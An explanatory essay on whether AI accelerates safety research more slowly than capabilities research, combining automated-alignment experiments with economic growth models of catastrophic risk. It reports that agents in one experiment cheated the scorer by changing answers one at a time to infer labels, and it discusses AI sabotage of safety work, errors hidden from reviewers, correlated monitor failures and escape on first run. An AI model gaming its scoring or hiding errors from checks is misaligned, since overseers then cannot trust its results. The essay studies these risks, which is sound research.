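Nate Soares made the argument with numbers in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was replying to researchers who justified work that advances AI capabilities by saying that it advanced alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) even more.

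In the note's simplified model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take at least 25 years. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, making it arrive two years earlier is fatal, even if researchers complete all 900 parallel years in exchange, because the 25-year pieces would still be unfinished.

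Forty researchers with perfect coordination would finish in 25 years, with four taking the long pieces and 36 sharing the rest. Four thousand researchers would take just as long. So λ is effectively 1 up to 40 researchers and 0 beyond that, which is a stricter assumption than a low but constant λ.

Soares admits that some kinds of research are easier to divide among people than others. Many people can observe the behaviour of existing AI systems at the same time. Developing the right concepts for thinking about minds is hard to divide, and might even require a new generation of researchers who grew up with an earlier, flawed framework.

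Readers raised three main objections:

- The model has no counterpart for building AI. If development also contains long serial pieces, work on its parallel parts does not bring the deadline closer.
- The examples come from mathematics and theory, and engineering usually divides much better, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Another reader replied that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem.
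- Alignment may not need a complete theory. A practical craft that works for the current generation of AI could be enough if those systems then help to align the next.

If the third objection is right, safety research would face a series of shorter problems instead of one 25-year problem, but it would have to stay ahead of AI development at every step. The 25 years also refer to human thinking time, and faster AI researchers might need less.

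### A forecast for ten research areas

A 2026 forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and predicts the order in which AI will make progress in them ten times as fast as it is today. The forecaster spent about a week on it and describes the conclusions as very uncertain.

Each area received a score from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to automation. The scores combine the forecaster's judgements with ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The table shows the averages for the two groups and how much each factor contributes to the gap between them.

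| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour, rather than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering, rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk that AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
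| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Capability areas score 6.45 on average and safety areas 5.21. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, scores highest at 7.35, followed by training efficiency at 7.09. Data generation and post-training also rank above every safety area. The exception among capability areas is better algorithms for pre-training, a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Research on these algorithms needs so much computing power that they rank below tests for dangerous capabilities, AI control (preventing harm even from AI systems that resist oversight) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

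The result depends heavily on two weights. Removing the feedback factor shrinks the gap between the groups from 1.24 to 0.08, and doubling the weight on computing power shrinks it to 0.14. Much of the discussion focused on the sabotage factor, but the gap is still 0.94 without it. One commenter argued that AI systems may or may not scheme against their developers, so the forecast should allow for a scenario in which safety research keeps up. The forecaster agreed that a better model would do so, but pointed out that removing the sabotage factor did not change the conclusion.

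The same commenter expected safety research to gain an advantage eventually, as AI systems take on longer tasks. Once systems can handle week-long tasks, testing whether a new one is better may take weeks, while many safety experiments would still be short. Another commenter noted that some safety work benefits from large quantities of mediocre output. For example, researchers can use thousands of crude examples of sabotage to test a monitoring system, but would gain little from as many poor ideas for pre-training.

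The forecast supports a lower f for safety, mainly because AI learns and works better where success is easy to check. It does not address how well work divides among researchers (λ) or whether problems get harder (β).

### What happened when AI did safety research

Recent experiments test f more directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave nine Claude agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct labels.

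Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used a probe of the strong model's internal activity, a technique from interpretability research.

The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods and submit unlimited solutions for scoring. They also found ways to cheat, such as changing one answer at a time to work out the correct labels from the score. The best method worked on new mathematics and coding data, but a second method failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that this was partly because of their set-up.

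Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and following harmful requests. The agents proposed and tested training methods, then improved on the results. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

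For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of these problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 attempts. Starting agents from the human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

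In both experiments, people had already decided what to measure, which is the part of the research that is hardest to check. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) supports this. It found that humans still played a pivotal role in creating new AI benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas for them, and that current agents were not good enough at locating cheating.

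*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains why some safety research may be hard to hand over to AI. Developers can train a model, measure its performance and try again, but safety researchers can't safely release a powerful system to find out whether it causes a catastrophe. They must rely on indirect tests and judge how much those reveal. People often get these judgments wrong, and AI trained on their approval may learn to produce errors that reviewers miss.

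Automation could then appear to succeed without making AI safer. In a growth model, both f and the rate of improvement in safety technology would be too high.

Development also includes work that is hard to score, so the difference in f may be smaller than benchmarks suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that METR's finding that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast applies at least to tasks that are easy to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real research tasks at OpenAI are messier than benchmark tasks, and that AI's performance on them improved much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

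### Do extra agents duplicate safety work?

The experiments also provide some evidence about λ. When Wen and colleagues let all nine agents choose their own approaches, the agents soon concentrated on a few, such as having a model train on its own answers, and duplicated each other's work. Simply giving each agent a different broad direction reduced this duplication, kept their ideas diverse, and led to faster progress and a higher final score.

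Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence. For flattery, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. But teams with more diverse ideas did not get better results, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help either. Sharing results probably helped. A team working on flattery closed 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score with a shared forum and 17 percent without one, although each figure comes from a single run.

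Neither experiment compared teams of different sizes under the same conditions, so neither gives a value for λ. Both also used problems where an agent can try an idea and get a score within hours, the kind Soares expects to be easy to divide. The claim that theoretical safety research has a low λ remains untested.

Even when agents divide the work efficiently, they may repeat one another's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of a model share training data and methods, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Suppose each of three safety checks misses a dangerous system 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss it 10 percent of the time, and adding more such checks wouldn't help.

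### Do safety problems get harder as AI improves?

Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect a high β in safety research. Their agents could test a method with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. But some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. If one test takes five days instead of 30 minutes, an agent gets 1/240 as many chances to learn from a result in the same period. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

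This argument is about future problems and provides no estimate of β. Zvi reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns in AI development at Anthropic, but nobody has published a similar investigation of safety research.

Safety problems can also get harder because AI systems become more capable, even if safety researchers have made no progress. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable systems to produce work that is harder to check and to have more ways of misbehaving. These effects lower p in the equation above and could make it negative. A negative p would slow safety research whenever development advances, whereas β slows it only as safety research itself succeeds.

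But better AI can also make safety research easier. One of Soares's readers said that researchers could interpret most of the features learned by large image-recognition networks trained on photographs, but not those learned by smaller networks trained on handwritten digits. Some interpretability research may therefore have to wait for more capable models.

The best evidence on whether safety methods keep working as models get stronger is mixed. The method that Wen and colleagues tried at production scale did not work there, but the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they were developed on.

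Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an alignment test, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten known problems. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, so the result is weak evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

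## Does a slower safety sector change what growth models say about catastrophic risk?

A slower safety sector can make catastrophic risk grow over time when it would otherwise fade. Whether it does depends mostly on how society divides its people between safety and other work. If those shares stay fixed, the gap in research productivity between the sectors helps decide whether the hazard rate rises or falls. If people move into safety as they get richer, the long-run outcome usually depends on how productive safety research itself is, rather than on how far it lags behind other research.

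### Why would richer people spend more on safety?

*Life and Growth* (Charles Jones, 2011; published in a journal in 2016) adds life-saving technology to a standard growth model. In the model, some researchers improve consumer goods, while others improve goods that keep people alive, such as medicines and seatbelts. Each sector also employs workers who produce its goods.

How people should be divided between the sectors depends on how much they value staying alive. Jones writes a person's well-being in a given year as

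u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption per person, and ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. The exponent γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. The value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption, is then

ū · c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption. Suppose γ is 1.5, a person consumes $20,000 a year, and a year of life is worth four times that, or $80,000. If consumption quadruples to $80,000, a year of life becomes worth ten times consumption, or $800,000. People who already consume a lot gain more from living extra years than from consuming more each year.

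If γ is high enough, the best policy is therefore to move a growing share of workers and researchers into saving lives, even though consumption then grows more slowly than it could. Jones finds some support for this in health's share of US research spending, which rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, though other causes could also explain that rise.

Jones gave both sectors the same λ and φ to make clear where the results came from, and noted that other modellers could relax this assumption. Relaxing it would make little difference to whether risk rises or falls in this model. Consumer goods do not cause deaths in the model, so the death rate falls as long as life-saving technology improves at all, and less productive medical research would only slow the fall.

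### What does Aschenbrenner's model add?

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, adapted Jones's model to catastrophes that could end civilisation, and made consumption itself a source of danger:

hazard rate = constant × C^ε · H^(−ψ)

C is the world's total consumption, and H is its total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls and protection against laboratory leaks. If consumption rises by 1 percent, the hazard rate rises by ε percent. If safety goods rise by 1 percent, it falls by ψ percent. (Aschenbrenner writes β for ψ and α for κ.)

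Each sector's output depends on its technology and its number of workers:

C = A^κ · (workers in consumption), H = B^κ · (workers in safety)

Researchers improve A and B through two ideas production functions with the same λ and φ. The workforce grows at a steady rate n.

When both sectors grow by 1 percent, the hazard rate changes by ε − ψ percent, so growth makes the world more dangerous if ε is larger than ψ. Aschenbrenner thinks this is more likely, because man-made risks seem to have grown over the past century even though the share of effort going into safety has probably risen too. But he found no good data on safety spending, and nobody can observe the hazard rate directly.

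If the share of people in each sector never changes and ε is above ψ, catastrophe is certain in the long run. If society instead chooses the shares that give people the best lives, the hazard rate follows an inverted U when γ is above 1 and ε is not too far above ψ. This holds even if people care much less about the distant future than about today. At first people are poor and put nearly everything into consumption, so risk rises as the economy grows. As they get richer, they value their lives more highly and move into the safety sector, and risk eventually starts to fall.

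Aschenbrenner simulated this path with γ = 1.5, ε = 0.4, ψ = 0.3 and a workforce growing by 1 percent a year. The simulation sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year and puts 95 percent of today's workers in the consumption sector. Workers move into safety first, and researchers follow later. This shift takes so long that someone looking at the few centuries around the present would probably see only rising risk. Eventually the hazard rate falls exponentially, and civilisation has a 19.3 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

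If the population grows at 2 percent instead of 1 percent for thirty years, the chance of survival rises to 20.8 percent. Risk is higher at first, but people get rich sooner and so move into safety sooner. A temporary boom that leaves the long-run population unchanged lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points.

### Do the conclusions depend on equal research productivity?

Aschenbrenner used the same research parameters in both sectors because there seemed to be no reason to think they differed. As the previous section explained, there are now several reasons to expect safety research to be slower, at least for AI.

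Readers discussed this point in the comments on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the post that announced the paper. One brought up Yudkowsky's argument that unsafe AI is easier to develop in parallel than safe AI, and another replied that the model does not cover such details.

A later commentary on the paper leaves open whether a larger λ in AI development than in AI safety would overturn the conclusions or only change how quickly people move between sectors, but elsewhere it states that the key results do not depend on equal parameters. It includes no derivation for either remark.

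To find out which is right, we can repeat Aschenbrenner's proofs with separate returns to research for each sector, r_a for consumption and r_b for safety. The results below follow from that model.

### What happens if the shares stay fixed?

With fixed shares, the number of workers and the number of researchers in each sector both grow at the rate n. Technology then grows at r_a·n in consumption and r_b·n in safety. Adding the growth in workers gives

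growth rate of C = n(1 + κr_a)

growth rate of H = n(1 + κr_b)

growth rate of the hazard rate = n[ε(1 + κr_a) − ψ(1 + κr_b)]

The hazard rate therefore falls only if

ε/ψ < (1 + κr_b)/(1 + κr_a)

When r_a and r_b are equal, the right-hand side is 1, which is Aschenbrenner's result. When safety research is less productive, the right-hand side is below 1, so risk can rise even if safety goods affect it more strongly than consumption does.

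For example, let κ be 1, r_a be 2, ε be 0.4 and ψ be 0.5, so that ε/ψ is 0.8. If r_b is also 2, the threshold is 1, which is above ε/ψ, and risk falls. If r_b is only 1, the threshold drops to 0.67, which is below ε/ψ, and risk rises. The switch happens at r_b = 1.4. Because a lower r_b can make risk rise instead of fall, the commentary's claim that the key results do not need equal parameters is wrong for fixed shares.

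With a workforce growing by 1 percent a year, the hazard rate falls by 0.3 percent of its value each year when r_b is 2, and rises by 0.2 percent when r_b is 1. At these rates, the difference in r_b matters far more for long-run survival than for survival over the next century. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving forever is 72 percent when r_b is 2 and zero when r_b is 1, but the chance of surviving the next hundred years is 92 percent when r_b is 2 and 90 percent when r_b is 1.

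The size of the returns matters as well as the gap between them. Suppose safety research is always half as productive as consumption research. The threshold is 0.88 if κr_a is 0.32, as in Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, and 0.67 if κr_a is 2. It approaches 0.5 as κr_a grows. The threshold falls because growth in the number of workers adds equally to both sectors, and it makes up a smaller part of total growth when research adds more. A twofold gap is therefore more dangerous in fields where technology responds strongly to research.

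The gap also matters more if knowledge itself is dangerous. One reader of Aschenbrenner's post suggested that once people know how to build a certain kind of AI, the damage may already be done, whether they build one copy or a hundred. If the hazard rate depends on the technology levels A and B rather than total production, the number of workers no longer affects the threshold, which becomes r_b/r_a. In the example with r_a = 2 and r_b = 1, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

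Fixed shares are mainly a benchmark in these economic models, but they are also a common assumption about AI laboratories. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) holds safety research at 5 percent of a laboratory's computing power in its reference case.

### What happens if people can move into safety?

We can start with the most that society could do without making anybody poorer. It could hold consumption per person constant and gradually move nearly everyone else into safety. Total consumption would then grow only as fast as the population, at the rate n, while safety goods would grow at n(1 + κr_b). The hazard rate would fall if

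ε/ψ < 1 + κr_b

If this condition fails, society can keep reducing risk only by continually lowering living standards, and at some point people would no longer find life worth living. Aschenbrenner concludes that catastrophe is then certain whatever society does. The condition does not depend on the productivity of consumption research.

It remains to show that people would actually choose to move. In Aschenbrenner's model, the best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is

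ψδV / (1 − εδV)

where δ is the hazard rate and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The numerator is the benefit of producing more safety goods. The denominator is the benefit of producing more consumer goods, after subtracting the risk they add.

For nearly everyone to end up in safety, the denominator has to approach zero, so δV has to approach 1/ε. That means the hazard rate must fall as fast as the value of life rises. When γ is above 1 and consumption per person grows at a rate g, the value of life rises at (γ − 1)g. Since the hazard rate also depends on C and H, we have two expressions for its growth rate:

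−(γ − 1)g = ε(n + g) − ψn(1 + κr_b)

Solving for g gives

g = n · [ψ(1 + κr_b) − ε] / (γ + ε − 1)

When r_a = r_b, this is equation 37 in Aschenbrenner's paper, and the same formula applies there when ε is above ψ. Consumption grows and the hazard rate falls only if ε/ψ is below 1 + κr_b. If the sectors have different values of λ, the ratio of safety researchers to consumption researchers changes by a constant factor, so researchers and workers still leave the consumption sector at the same rate.

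The next table shows how the hazard rate behaves in the long run when κ = 1, ε = 0.4, ψ = 0.5 and n = 1 percent a year. In the last column, people also discount the future at 2 percent a year.

| r_a | r_b | Fixed shares | Best shares, γ = 1.5 | Best shares, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | falls 0.30% a year | falls 0.61% a year | falls 0.12% a year |
| 2 | 1 | rises 0.20% a year | falls 0.33% a year | settles at 1.5% |
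| 4 | 1 | rises 1.00% a year | falls 0.33% a year | settles at 1.5% |
| 1 | 1 | falls 0.20% a year | falls 0.33% a year | falls 0.10% a year |

With γ = 1.5, the hazard rate falls at the same speed in the three cases with r_b = 1, although r_a varies from 1 to 4. Consumption per person also grows by 0.67 percent a year in all three. More productive consumption research lets society maintain that growth with fewer people, so more can work on safety. The consumption sector's share of the population shrinks by 0.17 percent a year when r_a is 1, and by 0.67 percent a year when r_a is 4.

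So r_a affects how quickly people move, and it can also affect which way they move. They move towards safety if the value of life would rise faster than the hazard rate would fall under fixed shares:

(γ − 1)κr_a > ψ(1 + κr_b) − ε(1 + κr_a)

If safety research were so productive that this failed, people would move towards consumption instead, because risk would already be falling quickly enough that less safety effort was needed. Risk would still decline.

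### When does the gap matter even with the best shares?

The results change if γ is 1 or below, because the value of life then doesn't rise fast enough to keep people moving into the safety sector. At γ = 0.5, once people are rich, a year of life is never worth much more than two years of consumption. They still move into the safety sector when risk is growing, but they stop when the extra safety isn't worth the lost consumption.

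When γ is low, the fixed-share threshold determines whether civilisation can survive, even though society chooses the best shares. In the table, the hazard rate falls towards zero when r_a and r_b are both 2, but settles at about 1.5 percent a year when only r_b is lowered to 1. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is about 22 percent, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If r_a is also 1, the hazard rate falls again, so catastrophe is certain in the previous case because of the gap between the sectors, not just the low r_b.

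Most evidence favours γ above 1. Jones reports that studies of asset prices and labour supply support such values, and that values above 1.5 are common. Two studies also find that the value of life has risen roughly twice as fast as income. But some research on how people spread their consumption over time suggests a γ below 1, and a survey of many studies finds that the value of life rises more slowly than income. The case in which only r_b matters is therefore better supported, but not certain.

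### How slow would safety research have to be?

Aschenbrenner's simulation gives a rough idea of how much a slower safety sector matters. It uses κ = 1, ε/ψ = 1.33, λ = 0.3 and φ = 5/6, so r is 1.8 in both sectors. With these values, the condition ε/ψ < 1 + κr_b holds only if r_b is above 0.33. The following table lowers r_b and leaves the consumption sector unchanged. The last column assumes that the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent and immediately falls at its long-run rate, so it leaves out the earlier period of rising risk.

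| r_b | Long-run change in the hazard rate | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | falls 0.24% a year | 66% |
| 0.9 | falls 0.09% a year | 35% |
| 0.5 | falls 0.03% a year | 3% |
| below 0.33 | cannot keep falling | 0% |

Halving the productivity of safety research preserves the inverted U but makes the decline much slower. The curve never comes down only if that productivity is below 0.33. If safety research differed from consumption research only in λ, this would require a λ below about 0.056 for safety, meaning that doubling the number of safety researchers would speed up their work by less than 4 percent. Yudkowsky's argument would therefore have to hold in an extreme form to overturn the model's conclusion that the curve eventually declines.

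This margin exists mostly because the simulation assumes high returns. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for κr in the whole economy and considers the lower end more realistic. At κr_a = 0.5, safety research would only have to be a third less productive than consumption research to reach the threshold of 0.33. At Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32, both sectors would be just below the threshold even with no gap between them.

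The ratio ε/ψ is even less certain. Catastrophe becomes unavoidable once ε is more than 1.5 times ψ if κr_b is 0.5, or more than three times ψ if κr_b is 2. Nobody has estimated either exponent from data, and Aschenbrenner describes the values in the simulation as illustrative.

The two exponents may also change over time. For example, AI that helps people detect engineered diseases could raise ψ, and safer ways of producing the same goods could lower ε. A society that fails the condition today might therefore meet it later.

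The long-run conditions depend only on r, so they leave out another effect of a low λ. Suppose safety research has a low λ and an equally low β, which leaves r_b unchanged. Adding researchers then eventually improves safety technology by as much as it would with a higher λ and β, but more slowly. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, half of the eventual gain from a small increase in researchers takes about 230 years to arrive when λ is 0.3, and about 690 years when λ is 0.1. Risk stays higher in the meantime, and the chance of survival depends on the total risk accumulated along the way. Two safety sectors with the same r_b can therefore have the same long-run trend but give very different chances of surviving long enough to reach it.

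For the same reason, r_a still matters even though it drops out of the long-run condition. If consumption research becomes more productive while most people still work in that sector, risk grows faster until enough of them have moved to the safety sector. Calculating how much risk this adds would require a new simulation of the whole path.

### What if society spends too little on safety?

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that real societies are unlikely to follow the best path, because preventing a global catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) likewise explains that markets and governments probably underinvest in prevention because other countries share the benefits, as do future generations, who cannot pay today.

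Other estimates suggest that the shortfall is large. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income per head, or $5,000 a year if spread over 20 years. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety research.

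The effect of spending too little on safety depends on how spending falls short. Suppose the world consists of 20 equal countries, and each counts only the lives of its own citizens. Each country counts only a twentieth of the benefit of safety, so people move into safety work later, and the hazard rate is roughly 20 times as high at any level of wealth. But as long as γ is above 1, countries still put more into safety as they get richer. The hazard rate therefore falls at the same long-run rate, and the condition ε/ψ < 1 + κr_b stays the same.

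Although the outcome changes only in degree, the change is very large. If the total accumulated risk under the best policy left a 74 percent chance of survival, 20 times as much risk would leave a chance of about 0.25 percent.

Suppose instead that society stops responding and never gives safety more than a tenth of the best share. Since the best share rises towards 100 percent, the actual share levels off at 10 percent. With the shares fixed, the gap between r_a and r_b again determines whether risk rises or falls.

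A single large increase in spending does not avoid this problem. In the earlier example, r_a is 2, r_b is 1 and risk rises by 0.2 percent a year. If society raises the safety share from 5 to 50 percent, this reduces consumption by 85 percent, and the hazard rate eventually becomes about 95 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The hazard rate then starts rising again and returns to its original level after about 1,500 years. If AI workers made the workforce grow by 100 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the same rise would take about 15 years.

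Keeping risk down requires a continuing shift. If the share of people outside safety shrinks by x a year, the hazard rate falls as long as

x > n · [1 − (ψ/ε) · (1 + κr_b)/(1 + κr_a)]

In the same example, x has to be above 0.17 percent a year, so the share outside safety would have to halve at least every 400 years or so. If r_a were 4 instead of 2, x would have to be above 0.5 percent, and the share would have to halve at least every 140 years or so. A wider productivity gap therefore requires a faster political and economic response. In the model, that response follows automatically from the best policy when γ is above 1, but in reality governments and companies would have to produce it.

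Rivalry between countries might keep people from moving into safety even as the value of life rises. One reader of Aschenbrenner's post worried about this more than about ordinary underinvestment. A government that fears falling behind may accept a dangerous technology however rich its citizens are. Another reader noted that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the later benefits of faster growth may never materialise.

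*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a successor to the 2019 paper, shows what can go wrong when safety does not respond to faster technological growth. In its example, the hazard rate is A·x, where A is technology and x measures how unsafe the world's policies and tools are. Here x falls on a fixed timetable, as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, total risk is finite and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and survival is impossible, because x does not fall any faster to compensate.

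In their main model, by contrast, policy responds to technology, and they find that faster growth then typically lowers total risk unless policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself is dangerous. According to the abstract of the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

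This newer model does not settle how unequal research productivity affects catastrophic risk, because it has no separate safety research. Consumption is A·x, where x is now a policy choice between 0 and 1, and the hazard rate is proportional to A^p · x^q, with q larger than p. At any given level of consumption, the hazard rate is then proportional to A^(p−q), so it always falls as technology (A) improves. In the two-sector model, that is true only if ε/ψ is below 1 + κr_b. Sufficiently unproductive safety research would correspond to p above q, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner rule out by assumption.

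## If AI speeds up both kinds of research, does total risk rise or fall?

If AI speeds up capability and safety research by the same factor, total risk probably falls, because the world gets through its dangerous stages sooner. If safety research speeds up less, each advance in capability comes with less protection, and total risk can rise. Whether risk rises or falls also depends on how much of the danger comes from living with advanced technology and how much from introducing it.

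### State risk and step risk

A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition. Asteroids are an example, since each year without a defence adds the same small chance of a collision. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from making a change, such as running a new kind of AI system for the first time. This risk doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes. *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

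If nuclear weapons carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 5 percent over fifty years and about 1 percent over ten. If the danger comes instead from introducing ten new technologies, each with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the total is about 5 percent whether they are introduced over ten years or fifty.

One technology can pose both risks. An AI system might escape control when a laboratory first runs it. If it doesn't, somebody could still steal or misuse it in any later year.

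### Why faster growth can make the world safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin their 2024 version with state risk alone. The hazard rate depends on the technology level A, so the risk at each level is the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Adding up all the levels gives

total risk = ∫ hazard rate(A) / (dA/dt) dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−total risk). If technology improves twice as fast, the world spends half as long at every level, and total risk halves.

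For example, suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for 50 years, then 1 percent a year for another 50, and zero after that. The overall chance of a catastrophe is 42 percent. Doubling the pace of research lowers it to 24 percent. But the chance of a catastrophe within the next 50 years rises from 5 to 24 percent, because the dangerous period now begins after 25 years and ends after 50.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* includes the objection that speeding up may not be worthwhile if the world is still well before the peak in risk and the peak is high. In this model, however, speeding up reduces total risk by more when the peak is higher, as long as the world will reach the peak anyway. The objection is stronger for people who care mainly about the next few decades.

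In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward. A sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the hazard rate is still rising when the jump occurs.

Stopping technological growth is the worst choice in the long run, because a constant hazard rate eventually makes catastrophe certain. Slow growth may not be enough either. With the parameters of the same simulation, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than t^5, where t is time. With a constant number of researchers, technology in the ideas production function grows as t^(1/β), which is faster than t^5 only if β is below 0.2. With the economy-wide β of 3.1, technology grows only as about t^0.32.

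In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive. This holds only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough to keep total risk finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any growth rate.

Their main reason to expect total risk to fall is that richer societies give up more consumption for safety, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model. If policy responds this way, faster growth also leads people to accept stricter safety rules today, because they expect a richer future and so have more to lose.

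### What if the steps are the danger?

To include step risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the pace of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ and halves the time needed for the same progress, so total step risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). It falls by 29 percent at ζ = 0.5, stays the same at ζ = 1 and rises by 41 percent at ζ = 1.5. A value above 1 would fit if several new technologies are more dangerous together than one after another.

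Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) in effect assumes ζ = 1 and no state risk. In one example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. With γ = 1, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and has a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. With γ = 2, the best policy is to use AI for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the best policy is not to use AI at all.

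In this model, speed does not affect the total risk. If AI produced the same 55-fold gain in half the time at twice the yearly risk, the chance of extinction would still be one in three. Stopping carries no risk, so the only decision is how large a gain to pursue before stopping.

Adding state risk changes this, because stopping is no longer safe. Suppose a stretch of progress lasts T years, with a state risk of 0.2 percent a year and a total step risk of 20 percent divided by T (which corresponds to ζ = 2). Total risk is lowest at T = 10, when each kind contributes 2 percent, and is about 20 percent at either T = 1 or T = 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise conclude, in a passage from the 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest growth rate may be finite but remains positive if there is any state risk.

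Safety policy can make faster progress less dangerous. In the 2024 version, once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total step risk as long as

ζ < 1 + q/(γ − 1)

where q is the percentage by which the hazard rate falls when society gives up 1 percent of its consumption. With q = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5 instead of 1. Before society has begun to make such sacrifices, the limit stays at 1.

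The higher limit depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases is one such measure, because a single programme can detect a leak from any number of laboratories, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they have not studied step risk thoroughly and that other plausible models might give different results.

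### What happens when safety falls behind?

All of these results represent technology with a single number, A, which covers everything from vaccines to engineered viruses, so an acceleration brings all of it forward equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speeding up vaccines while holding back the tools for making viruses may well reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research. AI could instead speed up capability research more than safety research if capability research is easier to divide among many workers.

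Suppose AI increases the number of researchers a hundredfold in both fields, with λ_a = 0.75 for capability and λ_b = 0.5 for safety. Capability research becomes about 32 times as fast (100^0.75), and safety research becomes 10 times as fast (100^0.5). Capability progress that would have taken 32 years now takes one, and safety research makes only ten years' worth of progress in that year. Each capability step therefore comes with about a third as much safety progress as before.

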